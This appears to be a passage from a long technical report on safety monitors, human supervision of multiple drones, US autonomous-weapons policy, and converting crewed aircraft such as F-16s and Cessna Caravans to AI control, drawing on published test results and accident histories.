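Coverage also depends on how the controller fails. Suppose a monitor catches every planner failure except the one in 2,000 caused by a wrong satellite position. Its coverage is 0.9995. Engineers then retrain the planner, which fails as often as before, but wrong positions now cause one failure in 20. The monitor's coverage falls to 0.95 and it misses a hundred times as many failures, although nobody has changed the monitor. A team therefore has to check that the coverage figure still holds each time it updates the planner.

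Each takeover also carries some risk. If the backup fails in one takeover out of 10,000, a controller that needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours will have one accident per 100 million hours, while one that needs rescuing every hour will have one per 10,000 hours. Auto GCAS has made only about a dozen rescues in 12 years, so its record is weak evidence that it could protect an aircraft whose software flew towards the ground every week.

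A monitor can lower the reliability required of the controller to a level that testing can demonstrate, but the controller must still be shown to meet that level.

### Wrong weight or position

If the drone in the earlier example carries a load that makes it 25% heavier than the figure in its monitor, the same braking force slows it at only 3.2 metres per second squared, so it needs 62.5 metres to stop instead of 50. The backup still takes over 66 metres from the boundary, because the monitor's calculation is correct but uses the wrong mass. The drone travels 10 metres during the delay and stops 6.5 metres past the boundary.

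The wrong weight and balance figures that caused the YFQ-42A to crash could also have caused errors in a monitor that used the same data, so a monitor needs its own way to check such figures. For example, it could estimate the aircraft's weight from the thrust and acceleration at the start of the take-off run, and stop the take-off if the estimate disagrees with the autopilot's figure.

Auto GCAS would compare the jet's path with the wrong piece of ground if its GPS position were false. If its data source fails, it stops working altogether. After an F-16 crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026, NOWnews reported that a former F-16 instructor had warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system gets its data from the jet's mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed. A monitor can detect missing data and switch to a cautious backup, but false data may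 look normal.

### Escapes that conflict

A jet diving towards a ridge can avoid it by pulling up, but may then hit another jet flying just above. According to Weber, the developers of Auto GCAS also built an air-to-air version, Auto ACAS, and combined the two into Auto ICAS, which can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the other jet. In some positions, none may exist.

Each aircraft in a group must keep its own escape route clear and stay out of its neighbours' routes. Quadrotors can do this fairly easily because a braking drone stops within the space it would otherwise have flown through. But a drone may still hit the one braking ahead of it if it has missed that drone's messages.

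Aeroplanes need far more room. An aeroplane banked at 30 degrees at 40 metres per second flies a circle about 565 metres across. Ten of them spaced 100 metres apart can't all circle at the same height, so they would need different escape heights or wider spacing from the start.

### Interventions that ruin the task

A monitor can keep an aircraft safe but make it much less useful. If a patrol drone's monitor steps in six times an hour, and the drone waits two minutes each time for an operator to clear it, the drone loses a fifth of its patrol time. The cause could be a faulty planner or an overcautious monitor.

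Setting the monitor to act later reduces both the number of stops and the safety margin. Auto GCAS can wait until the last instant because the ground doesn't move and an F-16 can pull up hard. A monitor that guards against other aircraft must act earlier to allow for their turns and for late messages. Phillips and colleagues point out that systems like ACAS Xu, which keep aircraft far apart, would raise constant false alarms in a close formation.

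False alarms can also make a group of drones less safe, because a crew whose drones keep stopping for no reason may loosen the monitor's limits or turn it off.

### A safe flight to the wrong target

A safety monitor can let a drone fly to the wrong destination. For example, a rescue team might order a drone to take medicine to a farm north of a river, but the mission autonomy might choose a similar farm to the south. If the route is clear of hills and other aircraft and stays within the boundary, the monitor passes every command, and the drone lands safely at the wrong farm. The monitor would also pass these commands if the drone were carrying a weapon, and the same mistake could then kill people.

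Engineers can program the monitor to let the drone release its load only within 50 metres of the coordinates the operator entered. This would prevent a delivery to the wrong farm, unless the operator had entered the wrong coordinates. But comparing positions can't determine whether a vehicle in a camera image is an ambulance. Checking that would require a person or a second image-recognition network, which would be as hard to verify as the first.

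## Human oversight of several aircraft

If no monitor can check a judgement the software makes, such as whether a vehicle is an ambulance, a person may have to check it. With a *human in the loop*, the software waits for a person to approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, it acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

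If the radio fails, an aircraft that needs approval to fire will hold its fire, but one that fires unless someone objects may still fire because it cannot receive the objection.

### One mission, three labels

Suppose a fighter pilot sends an uncrewed jet to patrol a coast. The jet plans its own route and the pilot can change it, so the pilot is on the loop for navigation. Another aircraft then appears five seconds away, and the jet turns before the pilot can react, so the pilot is out of the loop for collision avoidance. Later the jet detects a radar truck and must get the pilot's permission to fire, which puts the pilot in the loop for weapons.

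Any single label for this mission would be misleading. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* uses "on-the-loop" for a 2025 demonstration in which an F-22 pilot directed a drone. That term may be accurate for the pilot's mission orders, but it doesn't specify who would control collision avoidance or a weapon.

The labels also don't show how much a person decides. If a pilot approves an attack on "the six vehicles in this valley", the software may still choose the order, the timing and which objects count as vehicles. A pilot who receives ten requests a minute is formally in the loop for all of them, but has only six seconds on average to consider each one.

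### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can prevent an accident only if they can see and understand the problem, have time to act, and have a command that works.

An operator might be supervising two drones, A and B, that are flying straight towards each other at 40 metres per second each. If the operator's links to both fail when the drones are 2 kilometres apart, the drones will collide 25 seconds later unless one of them turns.

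The operator's map still shows the drones 2 kilometres apart. If the station marks the positions as out of date after five seconds, the operator can see that something is wrong, but still has to understand that the frozen symbols mean lost links, not hovering drones, and that the two paths meet. Suppose this takes eight seconds, choosing and sending an order takes another four, and a drone needs five to turn clear. The total, including the first five seconds, is 22 seconds, which is just enough time, but the order reaches neither drone because the links are down. Only software on the drones can therefore prevent the collision.

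If only A's link had failed, the operator could have turned B, but A's avoidance software might have chosen the same direction. A delayed order can also be dangerous. If the station stores "A, climb" and sends it when the link returns, A may already be descending to avoid B. Giving each order an expiry time reduces this risk.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of aircraft one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, at Brigham Young University, developed the idea for robots in the early 2000s. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to deal with it:

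fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, the operator can attend to four other aircraft while the first works alone:

60/15 + 1 = 5.

If a fault such as a slow radio link doubles the interaction time to 30 seconds, an operator who could handle five aircraft can now handle only 60/30 + 1 = 3. If the fault affects only one of the five, a full round takes 90 seconds instead of 75, and each of the other four aircraft waits 15 seconds for attention.

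The formula also leaves out the time people need to remember what an aircraft was doing. Adding five seconds for this to each interaction reduces the number of aircraft in the example to 60/20 + 1 = 4. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used simulation data to include several kinds of waiting, which lowered the predicted number of aircraft a person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation.

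Several aircraft can also need help at the same time. If each aircraft requests help at random, on average 60 seconds after it was last attended to, the chance that at least one of the other four will do so during a 15-second interaction is about 63%. Jamming could make all five need help at once. If each then took 30 seconds, the last would wait two minutes and fly 4.8 kilometres in that time at 40 metres per second.

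Coordination software lets an operator direct a whole group with one order, so one pilot can run a show with 500 drones. But if the coordination fails, the operator may have to manage the drones individually again. The Orlando pilot lost control of 43 drones, and attending to them one by one, at 15 seconds each, would have taken nearly 11 minutes.

### Experiments on workload and attention

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each had to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. That number does not carry over to drones, because a missile operator does different work. Cummings and Guerlain also suggest, more usefully, that performance drops once a person is busy more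 than about 70% of the time. In the fan-out example, three aircraft keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four keep them busy 80%, so this limit would allow three aircraft instead of five.

*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2024) measured the workload of a commander who directed drones and ground robots in a later, much larger field exercise at an American military training site. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm by giving orders to groups of vehicles, but weak evidence about safety, because an overloaded commander can finish a mission without noticing that one drone did something dangerous.

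Too little work is also a problem. In a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its double jumps, which came about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Someone supervising reliable drones might wait weeks for a serious fault, so improving the software can make its remaining failures harder to catch.

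*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, its users followed the instructions about 65% of the time.

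A supervisor who misses 41% of failures has a coverage of 0.59, in the terms used for safety monitors. That would cut the rate of unsafe failures by a factor of only about 2.4. The Mälardalen swarm design needs a coverage above 0.9991. Trained operators may do better than students, though the same research group also found automation bias in professional pilots.

A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or from AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the study is better evidence about who needs training than about how operators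 would behave in combat.

### Fighter pilots directing drones

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than an operator on the ground. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to control an MQ-20 drone over Nevada, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. An executive of General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, has acknowledged that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons.

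In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 again, this time with government autonomy software and Autonodyne's Bashi interface. The pilot changed the drone's waypoints and ordered patrols and simulated attacks. SlashGear reports that Bashi replaced the tablet, but *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes Bashi as a tablet. The February change may therefore have been mainly in the software, which could still help the pilot if it needed fewer taps. The F-35 demonstration in Singsit's article, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, also tested a data link that works beyond line of sight.

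ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in the October 2026 flight, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A instead of an MQ-20, and the combat tasks were again simulated. The pilot makes the higher-level tactical decisions, according to Airforce Technology. Broad orders should increase neglect time because the pilot does not have to correct each turn. But the announcement includes no measure of the pilot's workload, and a flight with one drone does not show that the pilot could direct two.

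New Atlas reports that the Air Force plans to have 1,000 drones for 500 crewed fighters, which implies two drones per fighter. With the times in the fan-out example, each drone would take 20% of the pilot's attention. If flying and fighting left 30% of that attention free, the pilot could direct only one drone. Directing two would require a neglect time of at least 85 seconds, or shorter interactions.

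### One civil pilot with several drones

The FAA limits each pilot and visual observer to one small drone at a time (14 CFR 107.35). A waiver of this limit for a drone show gives little guidance for inspections or rescues, where the drones do different jobs and plans change in flight.

In *A New Air Traffic Control*, Audronis and Abramovitz argue for changing this rule. They work for Tempest Droneworx, a Texas company whose software lets one pilot supervise several drones, much as an air traffic controller supervises aircraft. The software gives each drone its own block of airspace and checks the positions of the others before sending it the next waypoint. In one arrangement, four multirotor drones work below 150 feet, each in its own quarter of the area, while a fixed-wing drone circles above them. A multirotor climbs or descends through the fixed-wing drone's height only when the fixed-wing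 drone is over another quarter.

The company tested up to six drones and reports no collisions, even with drones 10 feet apart inside a netted enclosure. It gives no total for the flights or hours, so the result cannot support a collision rate. The tests are more informative about whether the pilot has time to act and a command that works:

- In one two-drone mission, the first waypoints took less than a quarter of a second to arrive. By about the sixteenth stage, one took nearly 25 seconds, because the software had to resend a growing list of dummy waypoints. A firefighting aircraft at 70 metres per second would cover 1.75 kilometres in that time.

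- If telemetry fails, the drones freeze in place and a person lands them. At two minutes per landing, one pilot would leave the last of six hovering for ten minutes on a draining battery. A fixed-wing drone cannot freeze at all.

- Wind distorted the altitude readings of a drone the company had built and of a commercial model. A pilot relying on those readings could believe that two drones were safely separated when they were not.

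Audronis and Abramovitz recommend common standards for the messages that control drones, because models that were supposed to be compatible responded differently to the same commands. Such standards would help with the last two of the four conditions. To get evidence on the first two, researchers would have to measure what pilots notice and understand, as well as how the aircraft respond.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

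The US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that choose targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, once activated, to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS).

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launch, since the directive does not require someone to approve every shot.

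Several of the directive's more specific rules correspond to the conditions for oversight. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The directive does not guarantee a person any minimum time to decide.

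Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. They must also review a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those they approved. An overnight update could therefore need a new review, although a small change might not.

Some weapons do not need this senior review. They include:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
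- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against urgent or mass attacks, as long as they select only objects and not people
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. The same Collaborative Combat Aircraft could fall outside it on a reconnaissance flight, count as semi-autonomous when a pilot chooses each target, and need senior approval if it could choose targets itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters because the classification determines which review a weapon gets.

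The requirements above date from January 2023 and may have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Gallego's office published questions to the Defense Secretary about how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

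CSIS would extend the definition to software that assigns targets to other weapons. If a group of drones uses coordination software to pick targets and each drone only attacks the one it receives, examining the drones separately could miss the software that made the decision.

Other military guidance already describes a future with less human control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about future use and the official was describing current practice. Neither statement specifies which decisions are critical.

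### The case for close human control

Requiring a person to approve each attack gives them a chance to stop an error before other aircraft repeat it. People can recognise mistakes that the software has no rule for, and a wrong strike cannot be undone. A fault in target recognition can also recur on every aircraft that carries the same program.

The Stottler Henke flights offer some support for human oversight, because safety pilots kept the software's failures from causing harm. But each drone had its own pilot, so the trial is evidence for close supervision by several people, not for having one person approve the actions of a group of drones.

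Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He was giving a supplier's judgement of models like Anthropic's own, not a measured failure rate, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use such models in fully autonomous weapons.

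Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Part of that objection would apply even to very accurate software, because accuracy does not determine who should be held responsible for a death.

Human approval helps only if the person has information that is independent of the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had wrongly classified the jet as a missile and that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operators relied on that classification when they decided to fire.

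### The case that supervisors can add risk

The opposing argument is that when a danger develops faster than a person can respond, waiting for approval makes an accident more likely. Adding aircraft makes the wait longer, and jamming can prevent approval from arriving at all.

The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows how a late human order can cause harm by contradicting automatic instructions. One air traffic controller was covering two workstations at night. Less than a minute before impact, he noticed that a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course, and told the airliner's crew to descend. The two aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems issued compatible instructions, for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

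For weapons, CSIS argues that people cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of future combat. It reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone needs three to six people, and that most drones become useless when they lose their radio link. These are strong reasons to automate navigation and information sharing, but weaker reasons to let software choose targets, because neither finding measures how often software would choose correctly. CSIS also states that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to the strike by itself.

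The evidence favours automatic collision avoidance, where seconds matter and a simple rule can often identify the danger, and human approval for attacks when holding fire is safe and the person can check the target. The decision is harder when a drone is protecting a crewed fighter from an aircraft that is about to shoot, because the fighter's pilot could be killed if approval takes too long.

One option is for the pilot to authorise certain targets in advance, within a set area and for a few minutes. This gives the pilot time to think, but the pilot must decide before seeing the actual target. If the link drops and a friendly aircraft then enters the area, the pilot cannot withdraw the authorisation.

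## Converting crewed aircraft to AI control

*Conversion* means fitting an aircraft designed for a pilot with equipment that lets software fly it. Engineers have to connect a computer to the controls and replace everything else the pilot did, including tasks that nobody wrote down because any pilot would do them. Designers of crewed aircraft have always relied on the pilot being able to smell smoke or feel the aircraft shake, which a supervisor on the ground cannot do.

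### From flying targets to empty cockpits

The QF-16 is a retired F-16 fighter that Boeing converted into a missile target for the US Air Force. It first flew without a pilot on board in 2013. Flight autonomy keeps it steady, but it has almost no mission autonomy because a pilot on the ground makes the decisions and directs it by radio. It carries an explosive charge so that, when nobody is on board, range staff can destroy it if it strays towards people.

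An *optionally piloted* aircraft keeps a working cockpit and can fly with or without a crew. Sikorsky, Lockheed Martin's helicopter company, has converted Black Hawk military helicopters in this way. In February 2022 one of them flew for half an hour over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the work.

A test aircraft with a *safety pilot* keeps a person in the cockpit, ready to take control, because the software being tested is not yet trusted. The US Air Force's AI-flown F-16s are all in this group.

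Some conversions remove the cockpit. Sikorsky's U-Hawk, presented in October 2025, is a Black Hawk with cargo doors and a ramp where the pilots used to sit. This makes room for more cargo, but the helicopter can't carry a safety pilot, so its developers need evidence from other helicopters. Removing the cockpit also changes the weight and centre of gravity, the figures that the YFQ-42A's autopilot got wrong.

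A headline that software has "flown a Black Hawk" could therefore describe a flight with two pilots ready to correct the software, or one with nobody on board who could take over.

### The F-16 autonomy kit

The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) is a joint Air Force and DARPA programme to turn ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI. According to DARPA (2026), its kit has a new interface to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, including its sensors. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch.

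The F-16 suits conversion to AI control because its stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. A conversion kit can send similar signals without motors to move the stick. DARPA has not published where its interface connects to this system.

The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. This is a large advantage because an F-16's flight control software already stops a pilot from pulling too hard or flying too slowly, and it has been tested through decades of use. Engineers would have had to show again that a rewritten version works. But the existing evidence covers only commands from human pilots. An AI agent could reverse the controls many times a second, which no human pilot would do, and the software may respond badly to such commands.

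The first F-16 with the VENOM autonomy kit flew two years after the modifications began, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that pilots flew the converted jets in June 2026 to check that everything still worked, and that an AI agent took control in the air in July. These flights followed months of ground tests and simulations dating back to 2024. Pilots in the cockpit monitored the agents, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of flights, the hours under AI control, the manoeuvres or how often a pilot took over.

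DARPA plans to move from flying single AI-controlled jets to flying them in groups, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. If every F-16 keeps its pilot, a group of four will have four people ready to correct a coordination fault, while uncrewed jets running the same software would have no pilots aboard to do so.

### What the X-62A has flown

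Most of the flight evidence comes from one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used it for decades to imitate other aircraft and test control software.

Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reported that an AI agent had flown the VISTA X-62 for more than 17 hours. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on these early flights but some differences from the simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned air combat in billions of simulated fights, and the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the real flights.

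In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights (close-range combat) against an F-16 with a human pilot. The jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot could hardly have prevented a collision in that time, so the team had to make sure beforehand that the jets would not point at each other at that distance.

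Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots in the X-62A never had to take over from the AI. It counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights. If no takeovers were needed in 21 identical and independent flights, the 95% upper limit on the chance of needing one would be 13% per flight. These flights were not identical, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Officials declined to say how often the AI won the dogfights.

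"Never had to take over" leaves out interventions by the X-62A's *safety trips*, a form of run-time assurance dating from the 1990s that The Air Current describes. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, they disconnect the experimental software, steady the aircraft and hand control to the safety pilot. An assessor would have to count each trip as a possible failure, but the published accounts of the dogfights do not give the number of trips.

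In autumn 2025, student test pilots and Lockheed Martin tested whether AI agents could dodge simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. They wanted to see whether agents trained in simple, randomised simulations would behave the same way in a real jet. Aerospace America, a magazine, reports about six flights with at least five agents. A crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly. They took back control once the jet had escaped the missile or been hit, or if the agent exceeded a safety limit.

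Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. The participants measured success by whether the agents made the move from simulation to flight, and said that they did. Some missiles were impossible to avoid, and the participants did not publish how many the agents dodged or how many runs ended at a safety limit. Defense One (2026) reported that an agent evaded a missile without the pilot's control, which is true only of the manoeuvre, not the whole flight.

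The opponents in the X-62A tests were easier to find than real ones. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, pointed out that the aircraft's agents received no data from real-world sensors and faced no enemy interference or uncooperative opponents.

In tests in April 2026, an infrared sensor tracked a real T-38 training jet, and an AI agent used the sensor's data to steer the X-62A into position to intercept it. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a company vice president said that its AI could close the gap from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The company did not publish the number of attempts. Even if there were only 27, all independent and successful, the failure rate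 could be as high as 10%. No account describes the T-38 trying to escape.

A parallel programme that month tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that an earlier monitor completed 14 test points on the X-62A, but with a human pilot giving the commands.

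| Trial | Flights | Runs | Takeovers by the safety pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, first AI flights and dogfights, 2022–2023 | 21, perhaps plus the dogfights | Not published | None; number of automatic trips not published |
| X-62A, missile evasion, autumn 2025 | About 6 | More than 100 test points | After every run; number due to a safety limit not published |
| X-62A, intercepts of a T-38, April 2026 | 8 | 27 intercepts | Not published |
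| VENOM F-16s, from July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Cargo planes

Civil companies are converting small cargo planes, mainly to spend less on pilots for short flights between small airports. The California company Reliable Robotics is converting the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, and flew one with no one on board in 2023. A remote pilot supervises the aircraft.

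The remote pilot cannot look out of the window for other traffic, so the company needs another way to spot it. Aerospace Testing International reported in April 2026 that Reliable had tested one for the FAA around Hollister airport in California. The system uses ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance software that includes ACAS Xu, to warn the remote pilot about nearby aircraft and suggest a manoeuvre. In scripted encounters, ACAS X behaved differently near the airport than en route. Some difference is necessary because aircraft circling to land pass much closer to one another than aircraft in cruise, and a warning distance that suits cruising would set off constant alarms near an airport.

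The FAA accepted Reliable's certification plan in 2023. The plan sets out the evidence the company must produce before its system can be certified. The collision-avoidance hardware and ground radar in the 2026 tests were still prototypes, and the results went to committees preparing the next standards for such equipment. Certification of the whole system therefore still seemed some way off. Merlin Labs, another American company, is taking a more gradual approach and plans to start with its software flying alongside a pilot.

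### The pilot as a hidden backup

The *safety case* for a crewed aircraft, the documented argument that it is safe enough, often counts the pilot as a backup. For example, if the electric motor that adjusts a cargo plane's tail jams while running and pushes the nose down, the pilot feels the controls grow heavy, cuts the motor's power and adjusts the tail by hand. The designers can therefore rate the failure as major, a category that the targets for large aeroplanes allow once per 100,000 flight hours.

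Conversion removes the pilot, who could cut the power to a jammed motor. If nothing else cuts it, the plane dives into the ground. The jam is therefore now classed as hazardous, with a limit of once per 10 million hours, or catastrophic, with a limit of once per billion hours. These limits are 100 or 10,000 times stricter than the one that applied with a pilot aboard, but conversion doesn't change how often the motor jams.

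A simple circuit that detects the jam and cuts the power, as the pilot would have, is usually more practical than finding a motor that jams less often. If the motor jams once per 100,000 hours, the circuit has to succeed in at least 99 of 100 jams to meet the limit for hazardous failures, and in at least 9,999 of 10,000 to meet the limit for catastrophic ones. Like any safety monitor, the circuit also needs its own sensor.

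The motor is an easy case because the designers wrote down what the pilot should do. A conversion team can find other such cases in the flight manual's emergency checklists and assign each step to software, a remote pilot or new equipment. But pilots may also notice problems that the checklists don't cover. For example, if a mechanic leaves a fuel cap loose, a pilot may look at the wing and see fuel streaming off it, even though no safety case included that check.

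Some failures may be less severe on an empty aircraft because there is nobody on board to kill. A loss of cabin pressure, for example, can kill a crew but does little harm to parcels. The severity of a crash depends on who else is in danger. The ten-thousandfold reduction applies when a crash could kill many people, for example over a town, near an airliner, or when a converted aircraft carries passengers.

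Pilots also cause accidents, and conversion removes their mistakes along with their help. It is hard to compare the accidents pilots cause with those they prevent. Investigators record the crashes that pilots cause, but many of the faults that pilots correct go unreported because the flight lands normally. Crash records therefore make pilots look less useful than they are. Conversion also adds other people who can make mistakes, such as the remote pilot and the staff who load the flight plan.

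### What the 737 MAX showed about assumed responses

Designers can be badly wrong about what a pilot will do, even with two pilots on board. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that, before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull against it and correct the tail setting straight away. Boeing had tested this assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the nose-down movement, not the sensor fault that caused it in the accidents.

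On the real flights, the same sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of several alarms at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for how all the alarms from a fault would affect the pilots' response.

On the day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. Crews therefore saved one of the three flights on which the fault occurred. Boeing had counted on a far higher success rate, but with no pilots and nothing to replace them, all three flights would probably have ended in crashes.

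A remote pilot would have a harder job than those crews, because the pilot could not feel the control column shake and every reading and command would be delayed. If the safety case for a conversion relies on a remote pilot noticing a fault and acting within five seconds, the engineers should measure how long real operators take when every alarm the fault would trigger is active.

### Lost senses and missed instructions

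A converted aircraft needs a substitute for each of the pilot's senses, and one sensor seldom does everything a sense did. Reliable's system detects other aircraft, but a pilot looking ahead while landing may also see a deer on the runway. A pilot can smell hot wiring before a smoke detector reacts. Ice on the wings is a known danger for the Caravan, and in 2005 the FAA ordered pilots to check for it by hand as well as by eye before taking off in icing weather. A ground worker could do this check for a converted Caravan, but someone would have to assign it.

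Air traffic controllers give most instructions by voice and assume that the pilot can see. A controller might tell a pilot to follow the white Cessna ahead and land after it. Software has to recognise the words, identify the right Cessna and keep it in view. A remote pilot can understand the instruction but may not have a clear enough picture to find the Cessna. Hollister has no control tower, so pilots there announce their positions by radio and look out for one another. If the remote pilot's radio link fails, the other pilots won't hear the aircraft's position reports and may assume no aircraft is there.

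### Who has control

A converted aircraft with a pilot aboard has at least two possible controllers, and each may act as if the other were flying. Crews already have this problem with ordinary automation. In July 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, but a mode change had stopped it from doing so. The airliner slowed and struck a sea wall, and three passengers died.

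A switch like the one in the VENOM kit shows which controller the pilot chose. If a monitor has since disconnected the software, the switch could still point to "AI" while nobody is flying. The cockpit therefore needs a separate signal that shows who has control and that the pilot will notice while doing something else. A remote pilot with authority over the same controls would be a third possible controller.

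Even a clear handover is dangerous during a manoeuvre. For example, the software might hand control to the pilot while a jet is diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second, 1,500 metres above the ground. The jet loses about 217 metres of height every second, and pulling out at five times the force of gravity, at constant speed, takes another 750 metres. A pilot who needs three seconds to take in the situation will level off about 100 metres above the ground, while one who needs four seconds will crash.

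The X-62A's safety trips reduce this danger by steadying the jet before the pilot takes over. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. The team also keeps test software well within the jet's limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), which describes a plan for a similar test, explains that this margin gives the safety pilot room to recover. A fighter that could only use part of its performance would be at a disadvantage in combat, so an operational version would have to give up some of that margin.

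### Worn airframes and strained pilots

Software can stay within its programmed limits and still break the aircraft. Those limits are usually set for a sound airframe, but a converted aircraft may have flown thousands of hours. In November 2007, an American F-15 fighter broke apart during a turn within its limits, and the pilot ejected. A crack had grown in a fuselage beam that was thinner than specified.

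If inspectors find a cracked beam in a crewed jet, they might tell its pilots not to exceed six times the force of gravity (6 g). In a converted jet, someone has to change the limit in the right aircraft's software. Software that regularly flies at the limit can also wear out an undamaged airframe sooner. If fatigue damage rises with the fourth power of the load, a 9 g turn does about five times as much damage as a 6 g turn.

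Pilots can spot such habits. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots on early X-62A flights found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the other jet, and engineers added it to the training. Wear on a particular airframe is harder to notice from the cockpit.

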